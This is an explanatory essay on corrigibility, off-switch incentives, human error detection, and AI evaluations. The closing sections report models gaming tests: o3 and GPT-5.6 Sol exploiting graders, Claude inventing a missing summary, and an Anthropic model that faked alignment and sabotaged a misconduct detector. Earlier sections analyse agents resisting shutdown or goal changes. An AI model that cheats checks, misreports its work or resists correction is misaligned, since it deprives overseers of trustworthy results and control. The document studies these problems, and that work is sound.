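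Matthew Barnett drew a bolder lesson from the same models in his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He divides the problem of giving an AI system good goals into two parts: producing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting the system to care about that function. He argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, used to describe both parts as hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed the first to be easier than they had thought.

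Barnett's evidence includes a story by Yudkowsky in which someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. GPT-4 would not make that error when asked which outcomes were acceptable. Barnett stresses that GPT-4 gave usable answers about human values, whereas a system could understand those values and stay silent or lie about them. Developers could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome was good and treat the reply as a rating.

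According to Barnett's summary, MIRI's researchers replied that their argument had always been about getting a system to care about human values. One of them, Nate Soares, had written that most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all. Barnett accepts that they never expected AI systems to lack an understanding of people, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that only one of the problem's two hard parts remains. He also quotes another of the researchers, Rob Bensinger, who admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, which also supports Herd's account of timing.

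Another reply is that ratings as good as an average person's may not be good enough. Barnett considers a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with what Yudkowsky's early essays asked for. He may be right about the essays, but the work on proxies partly supports the reply. A function that matches ordinary human judgment is still a proxy, and an agent that searches very widely for whatever the function rates highest could find strange outcomes that the function rates wrongly. The risk is smaller if developers use the ratings to veto plans that the agent has made for other reasons, because the agent is then not searching for high ratings. Barnett's argument is therefore a stronger case for better checking than for letting an agent maximize a language model's ratings.

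### The off-switch game

Developers can also leave an agent unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when this works in *The Off-Switch Game*. They observe that an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. In their game, a robot instead tries to do whatever is valuable to a person, without knowing exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

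Suppose the storage agent from the earlier examples is playing this game and considering whether to delete some backups. The deletion is worth +10 to the firm if nobody needs them and −20 if somebody does. The agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that nobody needs them. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent asks a manager who always knows the answer, she will allow the deletion when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

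A manager who errs one time in five is less useful. She allows a good deletion 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than both alternatives. But if the agent becomes 99 percent sure that the deletion is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking her only 7.88, so it stops asking.

| Agent's confidence that the deletion is good | Act at once | Stop | Ask a manager who always knows | Ask a manager who errs one time in five |
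|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.88 |

With these figures, the agent asks the fallible manager only when its confidence is between one third and eight ninths. It drops the plan if its confidence is lower and goes ahead if it is higher.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result behind the fourth column. If the person always chooses correctly, the agent never loses by asking, and it gains if it thinks the action might be good or bad. The gain comes from the information in her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, asking would never be better than the better of the other two options.

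Their own model of a fallible person replaces the flat error rate with one that falls as the stakes rise. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. If she wrongly blocks the good deletion one time in five, she wrongly allows the bad one only about one time in 17. This makes little difference at the top of the range of confidence in which the agent asks, and it still stops asking at about 90 percent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

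An agent can be right to stop asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a toddler alone to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If the storage agent's 99 percent estimate is accurate, the firm also does better when the agent acts alone, gaining 9.7 points on average instead of 7.88. The harm comes from unjustified confidence. If the true chance is 60 percent and the agent still believes 99, it will make the same calculation and act alone, and the firm will lose 2 points on average when asking would have gained it 3.2.

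The agent's doubt has to roughly match its actual chance of being wrong. Developers can't just make it doubt everything, because an agent with no idea what people want is of little use to them. Common sense may make this match better or worse. An agent that understands the firm well has less to learn from the manager and can reasonably ask her less often. But common sense also supplies plausible but false explanations, as it did for Norman's family when they saw the casino billboards, and an agent satisfied with such an explanation sees little reason to ask.

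The game also leaves out other sources of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that could learn the firm's needs by reading its e-mails might disable the switch, read the e-mails, and then decide for itself.

### Errors that make an agent misread its instructions

The off-switch result assumes that the agent correctly understands how people's instructions relate to its goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models, which include the off-switch game, an agent tries to serve a person's goal while learning about it from what the person does.

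In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the person's wishes that only she knows. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the agent calculates the risky action's worth as either 2 or 54. The faulty agent is correctly uncertain about θ, and the person's orders might change its estimate, but it rates the risky action above the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1.

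The fault and the bad value of θ occur together in 5 percent of cases, which causes an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the person expects a net loss no matter what orders she gives. An off switch changes nothing if the agent can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty agent's expected score is 2 or 54 points if it ignores the switch and 0 if it obeys.

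The person does better if the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe action and switch off any agent that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a faulty agent can reach its aim by a route on which nobody can give the command, it will take that route. Programmers might offer the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then even a sound agent would shut down instead of working. They might instead compensate it for exactly what it loses by shutting down. Even then, a trivial gain from avoiding the switch, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else, would be enough to make the agent avoid it.

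Carey also examines a safeguard in which the agent tests itself. It obeys the person for a trial period and checks whether it can predict her choices. If it predicts them badly, it concludes that it has misunderstood her and defers to her from then on. This test can fail if the agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one, treats both as a single action, and performs the bad one whenever it chooses that action. During the trial, it sees her choose this single action every time, so its predictions are perfect. After the trial, it performs the bad action indefinitely. The gap in understanding that causes the error also hides it from the test, which is a serious problem for any agent that checks its own work.

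Carey's numbers show only that such failures are possible. A trained model has no line of code where someone could enter a person's preference with the wrong sign, but training could still leave it with a wrong rule for reading people's reactions, such as taking silence for consent. An agent can also go wrong without any such fault. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers cases in which every action that is best under the person's real goal is also best under some other goal. Seeing the person take such an action cannot make the agent certain of the real goal, however rational it assumes the person to be. For example, a clerk who empties the temporary folder when there is nothing else to delete might want a low bill even if records are lost, or a low bill with the records intact.

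Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify and that overrides the rest of the system, even if the rest is badly wrong. The agent must have no incentive to remove or bypass the module. He thinks this is quite feasible, although he does not solve the problem of exact compensation.

### Whether an almost corrigible agent would repair itself

An agent is corrigible if it is ready to let people correct it or switch it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible agent to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to use legal technicalities or manipulation to keep the company from firing them.

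Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most agents would tend to resist changes to their goals. Paul Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* quotes his claim that "almost all systems [will] protect their utility functions from modification", where a utility function is a numerical statement of an agent's goal. Suppose that the low-bill agent expects to save 1,000 dollars a month, and the firm proposes to rewrite its goal so that it also respects the staff's wishes. The agent predicts that it would then save only 600 dollars. Because it judges the proposal by its current goal, it counts the change as a loss of 400 dollars a month.

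Christiano thinks this will not be the typical case. He proposes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it accept correction. It turns off when she presses the button because that is what she wants at that moment. It needs neither new evidence about its goal nor a careful balance of incentives.

Christiano also makes the stronger claim that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences will help her make that idea more accurate, because it knows she would want that. It will also prefer to build successors that share her preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than on a balance beam. Developers would only have to get the agent's preferences close enough to the overseer's. Loosemore had predicted that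 almost any superintelligent agent would correct itself in a similar way, but Christiano expects this only from agents that already care what their overseers want.

The two claims are compatible because they concern agents with different goals. Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that values some future result, can foresee that a changed goal would produce less of it, and gives no weight to what people want its goal to be. According to Christiano, Omohundro treats agents with preferences about their own utility functions as a somewhat pathological exception. An agent whose goal is to do what its overseer wants, including when she wants to change that goal, can accept the change without acting against its current goal.

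Christiano assumes that developers can train such an agent, that its errors will be small, and that it can predict what its overseer would object to. He considers the last assumption modest, because an agent clever enough to devise a plan for deceiving its overseer should easily be able to predict that she would object to it, and more intelligent agents should predict better. He concedes that an agent that has learned to be corrigible may fail in circumstances unlike its training, and that its corrigibility would not protect against such a failure. He also warns that an agent that accepts correction only because correction serves its long-term values could become its overseer's adversary if those values differed even slightly from hers. He applies this warning to CIRL, much as Carey does.

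Christiano quotes Yudkowsky's worry that an AI system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle it re-examines. Nobody can settle this by argument, because it depends on what training produces.

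Whether an agent would welcome correction depends partly on the kind of error in its goals. An agent that wants what its overseer wants, but is mistaken about some of her preferences, has good reason to welcome correction. If training has instead taught it to want her approval, it would behave almost identically while she was watching, but it might prefer that she never discover an error. Developers could regard both agents as close to corrigible, but Christiano's argument that such agents tend to become more corrigible applies only to the first.

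The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal, because any other goal might give it a reason to resist shutdown. Introducing an interview with Harms, Robert Wiblin reports that essentially no empirical work has followed, and that nobody has yet built a benchmark or done a training run to test the idea.

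## What studies of human error show about self-correction

An agent with the same goals as its overseer still has to find its own mistakes. The common-sense argument depends on the assumption that people are good at this. Psychologists have counted errors in laboratories, hospitals, cockpits and simulators since at least the 1960s, and the share that people catch themselves ranges from none to most.

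### How people discover an error

Besides slips and mistakes, Reason recognizes lapses, in which someone forgets to carry out part of a sound plan. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake.

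*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) summarizes Reason's account of the three ways errors are discovered. People monitor their own actions, something in their surroundings stops or alerts them, or another person points the error out.

Self-monitoring works best on simple movements. In some experiments, people have to respond quickly with one arm or the other, and the muscles of the wrong arm sometimes begin to tense before the correct arm responds. Blavier and colleagues report that these false starts were ten times as common as actual errors, and that participants stopped all of them in time. This high rate of self-correction does not depend on common sense, because the participants already know which movement they intend and the nervous system only has to detect a departure from it.

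People's surroundings can expose errors they would otherwise miss, as when a door doesn't open because they are using the wrong key. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes a first officer who tried to enter a restriction into an aircraft's flight computer. The computer rejected it, and after another attempt the officer realized he or she was using the wrong mode. Designers can build in such obstacles only for errors they foresee.

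### How many errors people catch

Allwood (1984) asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistical problems, so that he could tell when they noticed something wrong. According to Alexander's review, they caught 69 percent of their errors. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) used the same method with 16 people who solved problems with a database. They made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them, or 86 percent, and they improved with practice.

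Both studies also recorded how often people failed to notice each kind of error. Rizzo and colleagues counted lapses together with slips.

| Study | Slips missed | Rule-based mistakes missed | Knowledge-based mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | 13% | 48% | not given |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |

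Researchers usually conclude that people catch slips easily but struggle to catch mistakes. Allwood's figures support this well, but Rizzo and colleagues' figures support it only partly. In their first condition, task difficulty varied over four sessions, and people missed all three kinds of error about equally often. In the second, people looked for a different item in the same record each time, and missed about a third of their knowledge-based mistakes but very few other errors.

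The kinds of error differed more consistently in how people noticed them. In the first condition, people recognized 72 percent of slips directly, but only 15 percent of knowledge-based mistakes. They found another 57 percent of those mistakes because a result looked odd and they went back to see why. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people likewise noticed their errors most often when a calculation produced an extreme value. They caught only 25 of 56 errors, and instructions to check the previous step eliminated nine.

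This helps explain why mistaken plans go uncorrected for longer than slips. Someone carrying out a mistaken plan is doing what they intended, so they usually look for a fault only if the result seems strange.

People appear to do better in everyday life. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, by the psychologist Abigail Sellen, is a diary study of nearly 600 errors. Alexander reports that 75 people wrote down the errors they made during the day and how they discovered each one. Only 15.6 percent of the errors required another person to step in. An unexpected outcome exposed 39.5 percent, and people noticed 11.2 percent from the action itself. Because people can't record errors they never discover, a diary can't show how many they miss.

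An observer can count the errors that people miss. In a study by Barker (1962), which Alexander also reviews, an observer watched nine nurses give medicines in a hospital and recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses noticed. More than a third were doses that a nurse had left out. The investigators estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, although its staff had filed 36 reports. The count probably excludes doses that a nurse corrected before the patient received them, which would make the nurses look worse at self-correction than they were. Even so, staff seldom recognized errors from patients' symptoms, because they had other explanations for them, such as the illness itself.

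Nothing suggests that these nurses had less common sense than the people who searched the database. People can usually tell within seconds that a database search has failed, but a missed dose often leaves no visible sign, and the nurse has already moved on to another patient.

Spreadsheets resemble the hospital ward in this respect, because a wrong formula can produce a believable number. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, estimates from earlier research that people write 95 to 98 percent of formulas correctly. Even at 98 percent, a spreadsheet with 100 separate formulas has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^100). In experiments, individual inspectors found 50 to 60 percent of the errors researchers had planted. This detection rate is for checking spreadsheets in general, and people may be better or worse at checking their own.

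Panko also gives detection rates, which he describes as rough, for different types of error. People find 85 to 99 percent of slips in typing and pointing, 40 to 60 percent of faulty formulas, and almost none of the errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, such as an omitted cost. "Almost none" is very unlikely to be true of every kind of design error, but the order is plausible, since someone who checks each cell in turn won't come across a cell that was left out.

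Panko argues that because people are unaware of most of their errors, they underestimate how many they make and overestimate how many they will find. In the off-switch game, the same kind of unjustified confidence made an agent stop asking when it should have asked.

### Persisting with a mistaken plan

People can also fail to use knowledge they have. Reason describes a children's game in which somebody answers a series of questions with "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then has to name the white of an egg. The vast majority say "yolk". They all know what a yolk is, but the rhyme brings the wrong word to mind before they use that knowledge. They usually notice the mistake a moment later, or when the other children laugh.

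A wrong belief about a situation is much harder to correct, partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) observed 36 marine engineer officers dealing with faults in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. The officers made 86 errors. In about a quarter of these they misidentified the fault, and in another 13 percent they formed a theory about its cause before properly observing the state of the engine. Alexander concludes from the study that operators tend to complete a task using evidence that agrees with their expectations, without looking for contrary evidence.

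On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. Another instrument showed a high water level in one part of the system. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. They kept the same diagnosis for more than two hours despite further signs of trouble, while the core overheated. Someone then closed a backup valve, by most accounts at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift.

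A later study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined how far control room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. A light that showed the valve's real position, for example, might have led them to the fault much sooner. These operators mostly did what their training had prepared them to do, unlike the operators at Chernobyl, who knew they were breaking safety procedures.

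The newly arrived supervisor fits a wider pattern. *Behind Human Error*, a book about accidents in complex systems, cites a review of several real and simulated emergencies at nuclear plants. When a crew had misjudged the state of the plant, it was mainly other crew members with a fresh point of view who corrected the mistake. The people who had made the diagnosis kept interpreting new evidence in light of that diagnosis.

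Outsiders miss many errors too. Blavier and colleagues describe a study by Doireau and others (1997) in which observers detected only 30 percent of errors. They noticed an operator's mistakes more easily than slips, the reverse of the usual result for people who check themselves. This makes sense because an observer can't see what the operator intended, and so may not recognize a slip, but has no attachment to the operator's plan. Observers did better if they were experts and if they watched the error as it happened.

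Gradual failures are hard for anyone to catch. *Behind Human Error* describes incidents in which automatic equipment compensates for a growing fault, so the readings drift only a little until the equipment reaches its limit. Then the whole system fails quickly, and some of the people in charge believe afterwards that the trouble began with the collapse.

### Knowing that an act is wrong

The operators and nurses did not know they were making an error, but the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, at Yale University in the early 1960s, had every reason to think they were doing something wrong. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The other man was an accomplice, and the shocks were not real. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the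 last switch, marked 450 volts. Many of them trembled, sweated or objected aloud, then obeyed when the experimenter told them to go on.

Later work has made this result less clear. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study in which Milgram's assistant examined what the participants had believed. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed that the shocks were painful gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Some of the obedient volunteers probably suspected a trick, so the famous 65 percent figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the experiment in a milder form, stopping everyone soon after the other man first demanded to be let out, at 150 volts. Seventy percent of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in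 Milgram's version.

The experiments still count against a simple version of the common-sense argument, because self-correction requires people to act on a problem as well as notice it. Many participants recognized that something was badly wrong and could have stopped, but carried on because someone in authority asked them to.

Seeing others refuse made a large difference. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two accomplices who appeared to be helping run the test refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the last switch. These volunteers presumably had much the same opinion of electric shocks as the earlier ones, so their opinions probably don't explain why more of them stopped.

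### What colleagues, checks and laws correct

In Alexander's own study of errors on commercial passenger flights, someone other than the person who made the error usually caught it. She read 1,091 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others in American aviation voluntarily report incidents, and analysed the 245 that described a specific error and how somebody discovered it. She could identify who noticed the error in 224 of these. Air traffic controllers caught 53 percent, the person who made the error 24 percent, the other pilot 19 percent and ground staff 4 percent.

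These figures come from incident reports, so they do not show that pilots miss three quarters of their errors. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude and corrects it a second later has nothing to report. *Behind Human Error* points out that incident reports count the errors that nobody detected and corrected in time. Alexander's sample therefore consists largely of errors that self-correction had failed to stop early, which may explain why she found no significant difference between slips, lapses and mistakes in who caught them. Pilots even caught half of their knowledge-based errors themselves, although there were only 24 of those. Her study is poor evidence of how well pilots correct themselves overall, but much better evidence of who prevents the accident when a pilot has not corrected the error.

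Controllers can catch some misunderstandings that pilots can't catch by checking their own instruments. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to 8,000 feet, but the pilot hears 9,000. The pilot climbs to 9,000 and the altimeter shows the expected number, so checking it more carefully would not reveal the error. The controller knows both the intended altitude and the actual one, and can see that they differ. Airlines and controllers therefore use read-backs, in which the pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can compare it with what they said.

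An agent with a mistaken goal would pass all its own checks, just as a pilot who misunderstood the assigned altitude would. But the pilot wants to fly at the altitude the controller intended, and will gladly descend once told.

Other arrangements prompt people to catch errors themselves. In the 120 incidents in which someone in the cockpit noticed the error, routine checks were the most common way of finding it, accounting for 31 percent of the total and nearly half of the lapses. A pilot who finds a wrong setting this way has corrected it personally, but often looked only because a procedure required it. People check much less when they have no procedure to follow. Allwood's subjects found only 2 percent of their slips and 5 percent of their faulty methods through checks they made without already suspecting a mistake.

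Organizations can also have several people look for the same errors. Panko reports that a software inspector working alone finds 40 to 60 percent of the errors in a program, and that a group finds 70 to 80 percent. If each inspector independently found half of the errors, two would together find 75 percent and four would find 94 percent. Inspection groups usually have more than two members, so their members probably make many correlated errors, in which several people go wrong for the same reason, such as misreading the same requirement. Even this level of detection requires software projects to spend about a third of their time on testing and inspection, Panko estimates.

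*Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts a "person approach", which blames errors on individuals' forgetfulness or inattention, with a "system approach", which looks at the conditions in which people work. British railways offer some evidence for the system approach. Researchers found that a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases in which trains passed red signals. If careless drivers were the cause, the cases would presumably have been spread across the network. The pattern suggested that some signals were hard to see, and a railway can move a signal more easily than it can make every driver more attentive.

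Legal leniency can also help people correct errors. An airline pilot who reports an unintentional violation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can avoid a fine, within limits, and the authorities do not use the report against the pilot. By 1998 the system had received more than 300,000 reports, from which airlines and regulators could learn about errors that people might otherwise have kept to themselves.

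Alexander excludes deliberate violations from her study because people already know what they have done on purpose. This is reasonable in a study of error, but it means that her figures don't measure how often people abandon a harmful goal. An embezzler whose transfers all go as planned has made no error by Reason's definition. Firms deal with embezzlement by requiring two signatures, hiring auditors and, if those fail, calling the police, rather than by relying on the embezzler's common sense.

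How much of human self-correction comes from the person, and how much from the arrangements around them, depends on the kind of error and how soon its effects become visible. As a rough estimate, individuals catch the great majority of their slips when they can see the result, and about half of their faulty methods. They are much less likely to catch omissions and wrong assumptions that produce believable results, and they depend heavily on instruments, required checks and colleagues to find these. Correcting harmful goals falls mostly to other people and the law.

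The controller, the arriving supervisor and the auditor all use common sense, and it contributes a great deal to human safety, but much of the benefit comes from people using it to catch other people's errors. An agent that corrected itself as well as one person working alone would have only part of what keeps airlines and hospitals tolerably safe. Its developers could supply some of the rest by adding other agents to check its work, but copies of the same model might not provide the fresh point of view that rescued those nuclear crews.

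## Tests of whether AI models understand a request and act on it

An agent cannot notice that it has botched a request unless it knows what the person wanted. Researchers have tested this kind of knowledge for decades, mostly with short questions. Tests of whether a model acts on this knowledge are more recent, and models do worse on them.

### From pronouns to opinion surveys

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example of two sentences that differ by one word: city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it. Readers know at once that "they" means the councillors in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, although the grammar is the same. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using many such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas, as a test of machine intelligence. Guessing gets half of them right, and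 people get more than nine in ten. The best program in a 2016 competition scored 58 percent, but by 2019 language models trained on similar sentences scored about 90 percent.

Larger tests followed, but within a few years they no longer separated leading models from people. HellaSwag, for example, requires choosing which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. People choose correctly about 95.6 percent of the time, and OpenAI reported 95.3 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. Such results are decent evidence for the link between capability and common sense, although a model can also do well because its training data included similar questions.

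Another weakness of high scores is that someone had to decide which answers were right. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) cite audits in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of a benchmark's answers. They argue that a high-scoring model resembles the people who wrote the test, and that other people might doubt its answers.

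Two of them, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, had already measured how much common sense people share. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, from their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their 2024 study, which analysed how 2,046 people had rated 4,407 claims. Each participant rated 50 claims, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. People differed a great deal. Of those who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89 percent agreed, and all expected most others to agree. But only 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

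The two answers determine each person's consensus, the share of claims on which they side with the majority, and awareness, the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view. The commonsensicality score is the geometric mean of the two. Someone with 80 percent consensus and 90 percent awareness would score √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same questions. The models averaged 71.9 percent, and 25 ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3 percent and ranked above 64.5 percent of people, while Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third. Within a family of models, one with ten times as many parameters scored 8.6 points higher on average. This supports the idea that common sense grows with capability, but the models' scores did not correlate significantly with how often users preferred their answers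 in an online comparison.

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The human participants might also have an advantage because the majority opinion came from them, though Nguyen and colleagues report that the results held up under a scoring method meant to correct for this.

The score also rewards sharing popular opinions, which is a bigger problem for the question about agents. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. It lost credit for disagreeing, although an assistant needs to know what its user thinks far more than it needs to think the same. Awareness of what other people think is therefore the more relevant half of the score. The two halves hardly differed, though, because most models almost always gave the same answer for themselves as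 for most people.

People also differ in what they want, which makes the agent's task harder than the older tests suggest. One manager considers ten-year-old contracts clutter, while another would never delete a contract. An agent that knew exactly what most managers think would still be wrong about one of these two, and could avoid the error only by asking.

### Models that cheat on tasks they understand

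In June 2025 METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, described reward hacking by several leading models in its tests. Some models often "solved" tasks by exploiting details of the evaluation instead of doing the intended work, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and published an attempt to repeat one of the tests. OpenAI's o3, released that spring, did this the most. When METR's researchers asked o3 whether such conduct matched what the user had intended, it answered that it did not.

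In the repeated test, the agent had to speed up a script that gives a language model additional training, while leaving the trained model nearly the same. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that o3 hacked the task in all ten runs, according to a second model that read the transcripts. Most of o3's reasoning was hidden, but one fragment in its messages read "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

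The experimenter chose this task because it was very easy to hack, so ten out of ten is not a typical rate. METR later tested GPT-5 on a much broader set of tasks and found 18 hacks in 789 attempts, or 2.3 percent, according to *EvilGenie* (2025). A firm would still worry about an employee who faked work that often.

Cheating became a much bigger problem for METR's measurements a year later. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance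 of completing. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which implies that the model tried to cheat on every attempt at those tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while the lower figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

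Both of the extreme figures are probably misleading. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't do a task that it may only have skipped, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Even the lower figure is high enough for the common-sense argument, because a model that can complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eleven hours must be able to follow complicated written instructions, and this one still cheated.

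METR notes that the wording of the evaluation's tasks and surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate partly reflects the test. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Clearer instructions and more reasoning

If models hack tasks because they haven't thought hard enough about what people want, more thinking should reduce the hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings, only some of them involving programming, where a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers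 than from friendly ones. In another, an agent has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. An automatic check, which the agent can read, tests only whether the answer is in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the check and invented a summary for the missing article.

All the leading models the researchers tested gamed their tasks at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least. The researchers then compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by rewarding it for reasoning its way to correct answers. The second model gamed its task more often in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent, so a model that had cheated in 10 percent of attempts would cheat in 13 to 27 percent. The average increase was 43 percent outside coding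 and 301 percent in coding, which made up much of the training.

This is evidence against the hope that common sense and good conduct simply improve with capability. Part of the effect arose because some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. But a model's inability to cheat is little reassurance about how it will behave once it can.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem either. The researchers ran six models at both low and high reasoning effort, and all six cheated more overall at high effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three. Each model also cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. People who blurt out a wrong answer often correct it after a moment's thought. If the models had been making that kind of mistake, high effort should have reduced cheating fairly consistently, so carelessness is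 unlikely to be the main explanation.

Plainly telling models not to use the particular trick available in each setting, such as withholding the rating link, worked much better. It lowered the average rate of cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In a setting where an agent could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, cheating fell almost to zero. It fell much less in coding problems where one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program could not pass them all.

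They also gave models an honest alternative when a task was impossible. When models were told to skip any task they could not do, almost all of them invented the missing summary less than 3 percent of the time, and Grok did so 7 percent of the time. The same approach worked less well in coding. Averaged over the settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but it made little difference to the others or slightly increased their cheating.

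These are large effects from a sentence or two of instruction, and they suggest that some of the cheating came from ambiguity. For example, "complete all the tasks" may leave it unclear whether a blank is allowed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities they did not catch, although most settings had at least one model that rarely cheated. They also note that their instructions named the exact trick to avoid. Employers will seldom know in advance which tricks are available, and a general request not to cheat would probably help less.

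### How learned cheating spreads to other conduct

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that learning to cheat in one area can change a model's conduct elsewhere, which is more serious than a faked test result. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a model hints about how to hack its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments that allowed the hacks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety research, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misconduct by models.

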